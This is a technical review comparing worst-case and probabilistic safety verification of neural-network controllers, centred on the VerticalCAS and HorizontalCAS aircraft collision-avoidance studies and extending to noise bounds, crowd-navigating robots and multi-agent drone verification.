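Researchers at Stanford University have used both worst-case and probabilistic models to verify VerticalCAS, a set of small neural networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In the worst-case study, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) allowed a range of accelerations, computed every situation that could follow, and proved the system safe. In the probabilistic study, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) assigned probabilities to the accelerations and computed an upper bound of about 6% on the risk.

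### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a simplified, open-source imitation of an early version of ACAS Xa, a new collision-avoidance system for large aircraft. It advises the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, on how to avoid another, the intruder. The failure is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

The state has five variables:

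- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, up to 8,000 feet above or below;
- the ownship's vertical rate, up to 100 feet per second in either direction;
- the intruder's vertical rate, with the same limits;
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft come too close horizontally, which counts down from 40 to 0;
- the previous advisory.

The countdown replaces all other information about horizontal positions. When it reaches 0, the aircraft need at least 100 feet of vertical separation.

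VerticalCAS issues one of nine advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" leaves the pilot free to manoeuvre. The other eight come in pairs, one for each direction: do not climb (or descend), climb (or descend) at 1,500 feet per minute or more, strengthen the climb (or descent) to at least 1,500, and strengthen it to at least 2,500.

Julian and Kochenderfer modeled the problem as an MDP with about 36 million states and gave it a large penalty for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and small ones for alerts and reversals. They computed a score for each advisory in each state by value iteration rather than trial and error, then trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory, to reproduce the scores. The networks take up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table of scores, but they select the same advisory as the table in only 94.9% of cases. Verification is needed to determine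 whether the differences in the other 5% can cause harm.

### Following every reachable cell

Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the intruder flies level, which removes one variable. They divided the relative altitudes, ownship vertical rates and countdown values into 653,600 boxes, called cells, with smaller cells where the intruder is close. For each cell and each network, they used Reluval, a tool that bounds a network's outputs over a box of inputs, to find which advisories the network could issue somewhere in the cell. This took 52.5 million queries but only 5.5 hours of processor time.

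They then computed which cells the aircraft could reach:

1. Start with all cells at τ = 40.
2. For each cell in the set and each advisory possible there, compute the altitudes and vertical rates that the permitted accelerations can produce after one second.
3. Form the next set from all cells that overlap these results. Include the cells at the highest and lowest relative altitudes, since an intruder may also arrive late from above or below.
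4. Repeat until the set contains an NMAC or stops changing.

This is an over-approximation, because it allows every advisory possible in a cell at every point of that cell.

The computation continues after τ reaches 0 because the aircraft could keep flying side by side and would then have to stay apart vertically. With the narrowest range of accelerations, the set stopped changing 29 seconds later and contained no NMAC. It is therefore a robust invariant set, so the proof holds for any length of time.

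### How far the pilot can deviate

The range of accelerations is the main assumption of the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer expected to need a narrower range than the one in the training model, because a reachability analysis counts any NMAC, however unlikely. They gave each advisory a nominal acceleration, then increased the pilot's allowed deviation from it until the proof failed.

| Permitted deviation (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation at τ = 0 (ft) | Smallest separation once the set stops changing (ft) | Proved safe |
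|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | Yes |
| 1 | 375 | 530 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | Yes |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | – | No |

At a deviation of 5 ft/s², the guaranteed separation exceeds the limit by one foot. The proof fails at 6 ft/s², but this doesn't show that the networks are unsafe, since the proof might succeed with smaller cells.

The next table compares the permitted accelerations with those in the training model. Downward advisories have the same ranges with the sign reversed.

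| Advisory | Training model (ft/s²) | Nominal (ft/s²) | With a deviation of 5 (ft/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −10.7 to 10.7 | −3 to 3 | −8 to 8 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | 8.3 to 16.2 | 12.2 | 7.2 to 17.2 |
| Strengthen climb | 10.7 to 16.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 to 18.4 |

The widest proved range is wider than the training range once the pilot has received an alert, and narrower only while the advisory is "clear of conflict". The restriction on the intruder is more serious, because the training model lets it accelerate at up to an eighth of g (about 4 ft/s²), while the proof assumes it stays level. Julian and Kochenderfer also widened all the ownship's ranges together, so it is unclear from the table whether the proof fails at 6 because the pilot responds weakly to alerts or manoeuvres freely before them.

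### A pilot who reacts late

In a separate test, the only deviation allowed was that the pilot could still be following any advisory from the past three seconds. Many NMACs then became reachable. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The ownship climbs past the intruder, and the network reverses its advice. If the pilot is late again, the two aircraft can stay close together while the network keeps reversing its advice.

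The remedy was a rule outside the network that allows only one reversal. If the network would reverse again, the system keeps its previous advisory. With this rule, the analysis found no reachable NMAC, even with the three-second delay. The guarantee holds only when the networks are used with the rule and accelerations are nominal.

### HorizontalCAS

The same study introduced HorizontalCAS, which advises turns instead of climbs. Its five advisories are clear of conflict and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The countdown starts at 80 seconds, and the ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. The analysis used 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion Reluval queries and 227 hours of processor time.

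Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but the proof assumes that neither aircraft deviates from fixed turn rates. The ownship turns at exactly 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3.5 for a strong one, and flies straight otherwise. The intruder always flies straight, although the training model lets it turn by up to one degree per second. Even a slight deviation made a near mid-air collision (NMAC) reachable.

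They then lowered the penalty for alerts and trained new networks, which tolerate a deviation of 0.2 degrees per second but alert more often. Two other tests failed:

- **Position errors of up to 5% of the distance.** In many cells, the networks could now advise both a strong left and a strong right turn, so they might keep reversing until an NMAC occurred. Computing the possible advisories also took about a hundred times as long.
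- **An intruder as fast as the ownship.** The over-approximation let it come closer than it really could, and in general an equally capable intruder can chase the ownship.

A further test showed how late the system can start to act. Safety still holds if the ownship could at first fly straight for 24 seconds without coming within 2,000 feet of the intruder, but the proof fails if it could do so for only 20 seconds.

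### Giving the accelerations probabilities

In their analysis of VerticalCAS, Katz and colleagues draw the ownship's acceleration at random every second. The table gives each possible acceleration with its probability in brackets. Downward advisories again have the signs reversed.

| Advisory | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0 (0.34) | −g/3 (0.33) | g/3 (0.33) |
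| Climb, or do not descend | g/3 (0.5) | g/2 (0.3) | −g/3 (0.2) |
| Strengthen climb | g/2.5 (0.5) | g/2 (0.3) | −g/3 (0.2) |

After any alert, the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The pilot also responds one second late, following the previous advisory rather than the current one. The intruder can have any vertical rate within the limits, and it accelerates at −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability. Each step therefore has nine possible outcomes.

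The states are again grouped into cells, and Reluval finds the set A(c) of advisories that are possible in cell c. The bound v(c) on the probability of an NMAC follows from the recursion

v(c) = max Σ pᵢ · max v(c′).

The first maximum runs over the advisories in A(c). The sum runs over the nine outcomes, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and the second maximum runs over the cells c′ that outcome i could lead to from somewhere in c. Cells that overlap an NMAC at τ = 0 have value 1. An adversary thus picks the advisory and the next cell but does not influence the accelerations.

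The adversary can pick the next cell separately for each of the nine outcomes, even if no single starting state could lead to all nine cells. The bound can therefore be higher than with the combined queries of Vinzent and colleagues.

### From 1.0 to 0.0605

Katz and colleagues first tried a smaller version of the model in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. They split cells in which the network could issue more than one advisory. To save time, they ran the network at a cell's corners first, because two different advisories there show that the cell needs splitting. Splitting cells this way took 11 minutes for the full model, while using equally small cells everywhere would have taken an estimated four and a half hours.

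These cells alone gave a useless bound of 1.0, because the second source of error, the choice of the worst next cell, remained. The tool therefore also split a cell during the computation if the bounds of its possible next cells differed by more than a threshold.

| Threshold | Cells | Time | Bound at τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such splitting | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 4 minutes | 1.0 |
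| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, plus splitting where the choice of advisory matters | 12 million | 106 minutes | 0.0268 |

Equally small cells everywhere would have required 236 million.

Analyzing the full model took about 10 days on nine processor cores. If both aircraft start in level flight and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict", the probability of an NMAC is at most 0.0473. The highest bound for any start at τ = 40 is 0.0605. In that start, the intruder is about 660 feet below the ownship and descending at 78 feet per second, while the ownship is descending at almost 100. If neither changed its rate, the ownship would reach the intruder's altitude in about 30 seconds.

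### What is a 6% bound worth?

To judge these bounds, we can estimate the risk without a collision-avoidance system. Suppose both aircraft start level at the same altitude and the advisory is always "clear of conflict". Under the study's distribution of random accelerations, their relative altitude after 40 seconds has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1,360 feet. The probability that they end within 100 feet of each other vertically is then about 0.06, ignoring the limits on vertical rates, which matter little here. The bound with the networks is 0.0473, which guarantees only a small improvement over having no system.

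Aviation authorities make this kind of comparison with the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with a system divided by the probability without it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that TCAS, the system now used on airliners, reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots respond. Proving a factor of 8 for the level start would require a bound of roughly 0.007. The comparison is loose, because the TCAS figures come from simulations of typical encounters and the bound concerns the most dangerous starting altitude. An NMAC is also much less serious than a collision, and the probability that it ends in one is below 0.1 according to the same review.

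The true risk with the networks may be far below the bound. The 2021 study compared the bound with results from 1,000 simulated flights from each of various starting states, and with a separate estimate for the original lookup table. Both were lower than the bound but similar, and the study calls the bound tight. However, its plots use a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.04 and 0.004 look nearly the same. The raw counts could have shown how much of the bound is over-approximation, because 1,000 flights would produce about 40 NMACs at a probability of 0.04 and about 4 at 0.004. In the smaller version, the bound was still falling at the last refinement.

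The bound also depends on the pilot's errors being independent from one second to the next. Katz and colleagues describe their pilot model as conservative, and a pilot who accelerates the wrong way one second in five is certainly a poor one, but the model makes long mistakes very rare. The probability that the modeled pilot accelerates against the advisory for ten seconds in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Real pilots can have a reason to persist. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS. If mistakes like this are more common than the model assumes, the true risk could exceed 6%.

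### Why this is not a controlled comparison

| | Worst-case study | Probabilistic study |
|---|---|---|
| Network inputs | 3 | 4 |
| Intruder | Always level | Any vertical rate within the limits, with random accelerations |
| Pilot after an alert | Always accelerates the right way | Accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time |
| Delay | None, or up to 3 seconds in a separate test | 1 second |
| Period | Unlimited | 40-second countdown |
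| Result | No NMAC | Probability of an NMAC at most 0.0605 |

With so many differences, the two results cannot show which method is more precise. Running both methods on either model would reveal little, because one of the two results is known in advance. In the worst-case model, the proof implies a probability of 0 for every distribution over the permitted accelerations. In the probabilistic model, the pilot may accelerate up or down after any advisory, so an adversary that controls the accelerations could keep the ownship at the intruder's altitude whatever the networks advise. A worst-case verifier would therefore reject every policy.

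The worst-case study gave engineers a guaranteed separation in feet and a limit on how far pilots can deviate. It also uncovered the repeated reversals, a mechanism that a single probability would not have revealed, and showed that a simple rule stops them. The probabilistic study provided some information about pilots who sometimes disobey, whom no worst-case proof can cover here, and ranked the starting situations by their bounds. Early in the project, it also exposed an error in the limits used to generate the policy.

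### Later work on these systems

VerticalCAS has become a standard and difficult test for verification tools. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) notes that three well-known tools could not compute its reachable states in a competition, and presents a method that can. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that related horizontal networks are unsafe.

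Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked larger VerticalCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons instead of five of 25. They took rules for advisories that earlier researchers had proved safe over unlimited time, and searched for every case in which a network breaks them. The intruder again flew level. They found two of the eight networks safe and six unsafe. In one case, after the pilot had been told to climb, the network changed the advisory to a descent, and an NMAC followed six seconds later.

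This does not refute the 2019 proof. Teuber and colleagues analysed different networks and included every state from which the rules could still prevent an NMAC, even with as little as six seconds left. The 2019 analysis covered only the states that its networks could reach from the start of an encounter. But Teuber and colleagues also searched for failures with climbing and descending intruders, and found some even for the two networks that were safe in level flight. The assumption of a level intruder may therefore matter a great deal.

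Another approach corrects the networks' mistakes instead of proving them harmless. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compared newly trained networks with the original table at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever they differed. The networks matched the table at 97.77% of the points for VerticalCAS and 99.65% for HorizontalCAS. The networks and corrections together fit in the memory of current aircraft computers, but the full ACAS Xa would have about 30 times as many states as VerticalCAS.

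The corrected system matches the table at every grid point, but the table may give bad advice, and a real aircraft's state usually falls between grid points. In the 2021 study, the estimated risk for the table was slightly below the bound for the networks. If those estimates are accurate, most of the risk in that model comes from the table's advice and the pilot's responses, so correcting the networks would remove little of it.

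## When does worst-case treatment become too conservative to be useful?

A worst-case query stops being useful when it is SAT for every policy worth deploying, because its verdict no longer separates good policies from bad ones. This happened with the probabilistic model of VerticalCAS, whose pilot could accelerate in either direction after any advisory. It also happens in the example of the robot and the wall. A gust moves the robot one cell closer to the wall whatever the policy selects, so three gusts in a row cause a collision under every policy. The robot cannot reach the wall within two steps under any policy. A policy that always steers away from the wall and one that always steers towards it therefore get the same verdict at every horizon, although their three-step collision probabilities are 0.001 and 1.

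Marzari and Marchesini (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that yes-or-no verdicts hide large differences in how often policies violate a requirement. But a single SAT result, which means the verifier found a violation, is not evidence of this problem. If another policy passes the same query, the query is strict but still informative, because it distinguishes the two policies.

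Four features of a safety problem tend to make the worst case uninformative. (Liveness properties can also fail because of endless runs with probability 0, which a fairness assumption may exclude.)

### Noise without a limit

Normally distributed (Gaussian) noise has no maximum size. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a system that adds Gaussian noise to its state at every step. After one step, the state can be anywhere, so the system can reach any failure region, whatever the policy.

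Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The probability of hitting a wall in the next step is about 16% if the wall is 1 cm away and less than one in 10²³ if it is 10 cm away, but a worst-case verifier returns SAT in both cases.

Cutting off the tails of the distribution makes the worst case finite, but it may still be far from anything likely to happen.

### Small disturbances that add up

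Suppose a vehicle drifts sideways by up to 1 cm per step and has no sensor to detect this. After n steps, its total drift in centimetres is S = w₁ + … + wₙ, where each wᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The worst case is a drift of n cm, which happens only if the vehicle drifts the full 1 cm in the same direction at every step.

If the disturbances are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality shows by how much. For any λ > 0, the average of e^(λwᵢ) is at most e^(λ²/2). Because the disturbances are independent, these averages multiply, so the average of e^(λS) is at most e^(nλ²/2). The probability that S is at least t is therefore at most e^(nλ²/2 − λt). This is smallest at λ = t/n, where it equals e^(−t²/2n). Counting both directions gives

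Pr(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−t²/2n).

Setting the right-hand side to one in a million gives t = √(2n · ln 2,000,000), or about 5.39√n.

| Disturbances | Worst total | Total exceeded with probability at most one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 27 (no improvement) |
| 100 | 100 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 539 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,387 |

The worst total grows in proportion to the number of disturbances, n, but the probabilistic bound grows only with the square root of n, so the gap between them is mainly a problem over long horizons. With 29 disturbances or fewer, the worst total is smaller than the probabilistic bound. Over such short periods, the worst case is not even very unlikely for some distributions. If each disturbance is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the probability of getting −1 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

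If the vehicle has 60 cm of free space on each side and the horizon is 100 steps, a worst-case query is SAT for every policy, because no policy can react to a drift it does not observe. The inequality also applies to the largest drift at any point during those steps, so the risk of leaving the free space is no more than about three in 100 million.

That figure depends heavily on the average being zero. If a slight crosswind adds an average of 0.054 cm per step, the expected drift after 10,000 steps is 540 cm, so the vehicle exceeds the one-in-a-million limit about half the time.

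### Weak feedback

Most policies observe deviations and correct them, which stops disturbances from adding up forever. A simple model of this is

x′ = a·x + w,

where x is the deviation from the desired position, x′ is the deviation one step later, and w is uniform between −1 and 1. The policy removes a fraction 1 − a of the deviation at each step, so a small a means strong feedback.

Starting from x = 0, the deviation is a sum of past disturbances with weights 1, a, a² and so on. It is largest if every disturbance equals 1, and it then approaches

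1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a).

A uniform disturbance between −1 and 1 has variance 1/3, and multiplying x by a multiplies its variance by a². In the long run, the variance V of x stops changing, so V = a²V + 1/3, which gives V = 1/(3(1 − a²)). The typical deviation is the standard deviation, √V.

| a | Worst deviation | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
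| 0.99 | 100 | 4.1 | 24 |

With a = 0.5, two full-strength pushes in the same direction take the system to 1.5, three quarters of the worst deviation. With a = 0.99, it takes 69 such pushes to reach half of the worst deviation.

If the deviation must never exceed 5, only the policy with strong feedback (a = 0.5) passes the worst-case test. The test does not distinguish between the other two policies, which both fail, although the probability of exceeding 5 at a given step is about 22% for a = 0.99 and less than 0.02% for a = 0.9.

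Liu and colleagues extend this comparison to nonlinear systems. In place of a, they use a number L such that one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L. They compare two ways of bounding the effect of Gaussian noise. The first chooses a level that the noise will probably never exceed, then assumes the worst possible noise within that level. The second bounds the combined effect of all the noise directly. When L is 1, the first bound grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the second grows with the square root of that number.

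One example is a linear system with two state variables and L = 0.93. For 99.9% confidence after 15 steps, the first method gives a radius of about 26 and the second gives 6.4. The exact radius, which is easy to calculate for such a simple system, is 4.3. Most of the first bound therefore comes from assuming that the noise always pushes in the most harmful direction.

Strong feedback only helps if the policy can apply it. Suppose a policy tries to halve the deviation at each step, but its motor can correct at most 0.8 per step. A constant disturbance of 1 then pushes the system outward by 0.2 per step, so the worst-case deviation is unbounded. If the motor can correct 1 per step, the worst deviation is 2, the same as with an unlimited motor. With random disturbances, the weaker motor is usually good enough, because a long series of strong pushes in one direction is rare. Karam, Tacchi-Bénard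 and Fiacchini (2025) use this fact in *Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances* to calculate an effective rate of correction between the rate without any feedback and the rate with an unlimited motor.

Worst-case analysis is tolerable when the policy corrects deviations strongly and the motors can overcome the largest disturbance. If the policy corrects weakly, the result mostly reflects how long the disturbance is assumed to keep pushing in the worst direction.

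### Rare events over long horizons

Suppose a controller fails only if its sensor drops out twice in a row, and each reading drops out independently with probability 0.0001. The worst-case query is UNSAT for one step and SAT for every longer horizon. The risk of failure is one in 100 million over two steps, about 1% over a million steps and about 63% over 100 million steps. The query returns SAT for all three, although the first risk may be acceptable and the last is not.

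Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem. They note that many safety-critical failures come from unlikely events over long horizons, which worst-case methods either miss or greatly overstate. In the sensor example, a check with a one-step horizon misses the failure, while a check with a longer horizon finds it but doesn't measure how long the controller can be expected to run before it fails.

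### Is the model too harsh or the approximation too loose?

A proof may also fail because of the verifier's approximation. A better solver may help in that case, but not when every policy fails under the environment model. Four tests help to identify the cause.

An engineer can check a witness by running the policy in the exact model with the witness's starting state and disturbances. If nothing bad happens, the approximation contained behaviour that the system does not have. The usual remedy is to split the inputs into smaller parts, although Marzari and colleagues note that this can take an exponential number of checks. Policies with memory are especially prone to false witnesses. Marzari and Marchesini explain that verifiers often give each memory value its own interval, which allows combinations that no real history could produce.

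If the replayed run does fail, the next step is to compute the probability of that kind of failure over all runs, not only the witness. In the feedback model with a = 0.99, a witness that reaches a deviation of 50 needs at least 69 steps with disturbances close to full strength. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of a deviation of 50 or more at any given step is at most two in 100 billion.

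When a worst-case proof fails, an analyst can shrink the disturbances until it succeeds. In the feedback model, disturbances of maximum strength b cause a worst deviation of b/(1 − a). For a limit of 10, the proof succeeds up to b = 5 with a = 0.5, up to b = 1 with a = 0.9, and up to b = 0.1 with a = 0.99. All three policies fail at b = 6, but these critical values still rank them by how much disturbance they tolerate. Julian and Kochenderfer varied the pilot's accelerations in a similar way. If the proof fails even without disturbances, something else must be the cause. If a search finds real failures just above the critical value, the approximation is tight.

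The engineer can also limit how many disturbances the model allows. If at most two gusts are possible, the two policies again get different verdicts, because the robot that steers away from the wall is safe at every horizon, while the robot that steers towards it collides even without gusts.

For a small worst-case model, an algorithm can determine whether any policy avoids failure under every possible outcome. If none does, the model is too conservative. For a larger model, an engineer can check the same property for the best available policy and for one known to be bad, such as a copy from early in training. If the good policy passes and the bad one fails, the check is useful even if it rejects some acceptable policies.

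Probabilistic methods can also be too conservative. In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025) tested a controller for three masses connected by springs, which had to stay within safe limits despite random disturbances. With an older bound on the effect of the noise, the controller found no acceptable plan if the permitted risk was below 4%. With a tighter bound, it worked on the same system with the same disturbances at a permitted risk of 0.2%, and all 3,000 simulated runs were safe. The earlier failure therefore came from the looseness of the older bound.

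### Measurements on learned controllers

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies both worst-case and probabilistic treatment to four neural controllers, including one that balances a pole on a cart. At each step, every variable the network observes has a random error between −r and r. The paper's tool, UniQQ, first searches for a worst-case barrier certificate that covers every possible error. If it finds none in time, it returns "unknown" and searches for certificates that give lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe.

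When there were no errors, UniQQ proved all four controllers safe. For the cart at r = 0.01 and a standard control problem called Tora at r = 0.02, it at first returned "unknown", although no simulated run failed. It then proved both systems safe using a less restrictive type of certificate, whose conditions can span two steps. The two "unknown" results therefore came from the restrictive first certificate, not from the worst-case model.

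Some simulated runs failed at r = 0.03 for the cart and r = 0.04 for Tora, so no worst-case proof is possible at those values. The cart failed in 207 runs. Zhi and colleagues describe 10,000 runs from each of 10,000 starting states, which would make the risk about two in a million. If the 207 failures are out of only 10,000 runs, the risk is about 2%. An operator would treat these two risks very differently, but a worst-case verifier would reject the controller in both cases.

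With larger errors, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever approached 0, so Zhi and colleagues switched to finite horizons. Using simulation results to guide the training of the certificates improved the lower bounds by 47.5% on average, so the certificates may also account for much of the remaining gap between the bounds and the true risk.

*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, measures the gap between worst-case and probabilistic results for single decisions. It analyses networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, on requirements that the networks were known to violate. Three worst-case tools, including Marabou, had found all of these networks unsafe. The StarV tool assigns a truncated Gaussian distribution to a network's inputs and computes the probability of a violation.

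| Requirement | Network | Probability of a violation | Share of the distribution inside the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1-6 | 0.000009 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 1-7 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 1-9 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the second and third rows, the two probabilities are equal, so practically every input violates the requirement. In the first row, only about one input in 110,000 does. A network that almost always violates its requirement therefore gets the same verdict as one that almost never does, though the requirements differ.

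The small probability is doubtful. Tran and colleagues also drew ten million random inputs and obtained an estimate of 0.0000004, which corresponds to four violations. At the computed probability, about 90 would be expected, and the difference is far too large to be chance. Violations are very rare for this network under both estimates. But these results concern single decisions, so they do not show how often an aircraft would get into danger.

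### When the worst case is the right case

An attacker who can alter sensor readings can choose the most harmful error at every step, so the errors need not cancel out. Over 100 steps, the relevant total is therefore 100 rather than 54. Abate distinguishes more generally between random disturbances and outside signals that an adversary may choose.

Worst-case treatment also suits disturbances with a firm physical limit. A motor has a maximum torque and a valve has a maximum opening, and engineers can often take such limits from a data sheet without collecting statistics. If a policy has enough control to withstand every disturbance within these limits, it is possible to prove that the policy is safe, which is a stronger guarantee than a probability of safety.

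A third case is a disturbance whose distribution is unknown. Assuming the wrong distribution can make a risky policy look safe. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025) gives an example with controllers that were allowed a 5% risk of violating their constraints. In a test with noise that produced more extreme values than a Gaussian, a controller that assumed Gaussian noise reached a risk of 10%. Bounds that assumed less about the distribution met the required confidence level and were still smaller than worst-case bounds.

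Engineers can also limit worst-case treatment to disturbances whose distribution is unknown. Liu and colleagues did this for a simulated one-wheeled vehicle that had to avoid three obstacles. Its turning rate had a bounded error of unknown distribution, and its whole motion was subject to random noise. They calculated a distance such that the noise had at most a 0.1% chance of pushing the vehicle further off course, and added that distance as a margin around the obstacles. They then showed that, without the noise, the vehicle stays outside these margins for any turning error within the bound. This guarantees that the vehicle avoids the obstacles with a probability of at least 99.9%.

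Finally, worst-case treatment works well for failures that a single disturbance can cause. The witness then does not depend on a long series of coincidences, and it may describe something that happens regularly. If the robot starts in cell 1, one gust is enough for a collision. The one-step query is SAT there and UNSAT in cells 2 and 3, so it identifies the only cell where the robot has a 10% risk of colliding in its next step.

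## Should other agents be modelled as opponents, as random, or as players?

Pedestrians, drivers and other robots can respond to what the robot does. This makes their behaviour harder to model than noise such as gusts of wind, which occur whether or not the robot is near the wall.

Suppose a second robot causes the pushes instead of the wind. It pushes with probability 0.1 when our robot is in cell 2 or 3, but always pushes when our robot is in cell 1, next to the wall. The three-step collision risk rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and the mean time to a collision falls from 1,020 steps to 111. An engineer who recorded only how often pushes occur would hardly notice the difference, because our robot is rarely in cell 1 and the share of steps with a push rises only from 10% to 10.8%.

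Other agents may also change their behaviour when a new policy is deployed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a hypothetical traffic simulator that predicts the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. A new policy makes a strange manoeuvre once in 100 million cases, which confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old policy never made this manoeuvre, so its test results cannot show whether the simulator models the drivers' reaction correctly.

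### Opponents that may do anything

A verifier can avoid modelling another agent's motives by letting that agent do anything physically possible. A proof then holds whether the agent is careless or malicious, but often no proof exists.

In an enclosed space, for example, a pursuer as fast as the robot can always catch it. In a circular room, the pursuer can go to the centre and then stay on the straight line from there to the robot. If the robot runs around the room, the pursuer travels a shorter distance because it is closer to the centre, and it uses its spare speed to move outward. The gap eventually shrinks below any given distance, so two robots of ordinary size collide whatever the policy does. The proof for the aircraft system HorizontalCAS also failed once the intruder was as fast as the ownship.

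Several opponents together can cause an unavoidable collision even if none of them is fast. Shalev-Shwartz et al. call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. A car with others in front, behind and on both sides has no absolutely safe action, because any of them could steer into it. The car could avoid this situation only by staying off every highway with more than two lanes.

### The freezing robot problem

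*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a problem with planners that make cautious predictions about a crowd. Once the environment passes a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

Suppose people stand at random positions, with 0.55 people per square metre, and each can walk at 1 metre per second in any direction. Roughly calculated, the share of the floor that nobody can reach falls from about 18% after one second to 0.1% after two.

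Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that predicting each person's path more accurately does not solve the problem. Even if the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, each additional person blocks more space, so in a dense enough crowd no good path remains. The planner's mistake is to treat people's paths as fixed. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder, for example, would move apart to let the robot through.

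Trautman instead predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. The model multiplies the separate predictions by a factor that depends on the distance d between two agents:

1 − α · e^(−d²/2h²).

With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two agents are in the same place and close to 1 when they are far apart. The constant h sets how quickly the factor rises with distance. In the most likely combination of paths, everybody therefore makes some room. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people always give way, because it would make the robot dangerously aggressive.

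Trautman tested several planners in a university dining hall, in 488 runs. With about one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way. Pessimistic assumptions about people can therefore make a robot less safe as well as slower. However, these results are empirical, and a planner that relies on cooperation is not guaranteed to be safe around someone who refuses to move.

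### Random behaviour fitted to data

Recordings of other agents can provide the probabilities that the opponent model lacks. A verifier can then compute a collision risk, which is valid only if the agents behave as they did in the recordings.

Showing that accidents are very rare takes an enormous amount of driving data. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors aim for at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. A car with exactly this accident rate would have a 37% chance of driving a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, without a fatal accident, so doing so would be weak evidence that a car meets the target. Other drivers may react differently after any change to the policy, so the data would have to be collected again.

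A fitted model of the other agents is easier to defend if they are trained policies that nobody will change. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, verified a team of five simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for three targets. They first trained decision trees to imitate the drones' neural networks, and the trees selected the same action as the networks in 97.9% of cases. They then used PRISM to analyse two drones at a time, representing the rest of the team as a random process fitted to 1,000 simulated runs. Adding the collision probabilities of all ten pairs gives an upper bound on the probability of any collision, if the pair probabilities are correct.

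| Event | Requirement | PRISM result for the trees | Simulation of the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team captures all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The team met 16 of 18 requirements, and the analysis took 52 minutes. With three drones, Farooq and Iqbal could also check the complete model, which gave a collision risk of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from adding up the risks for each pair.

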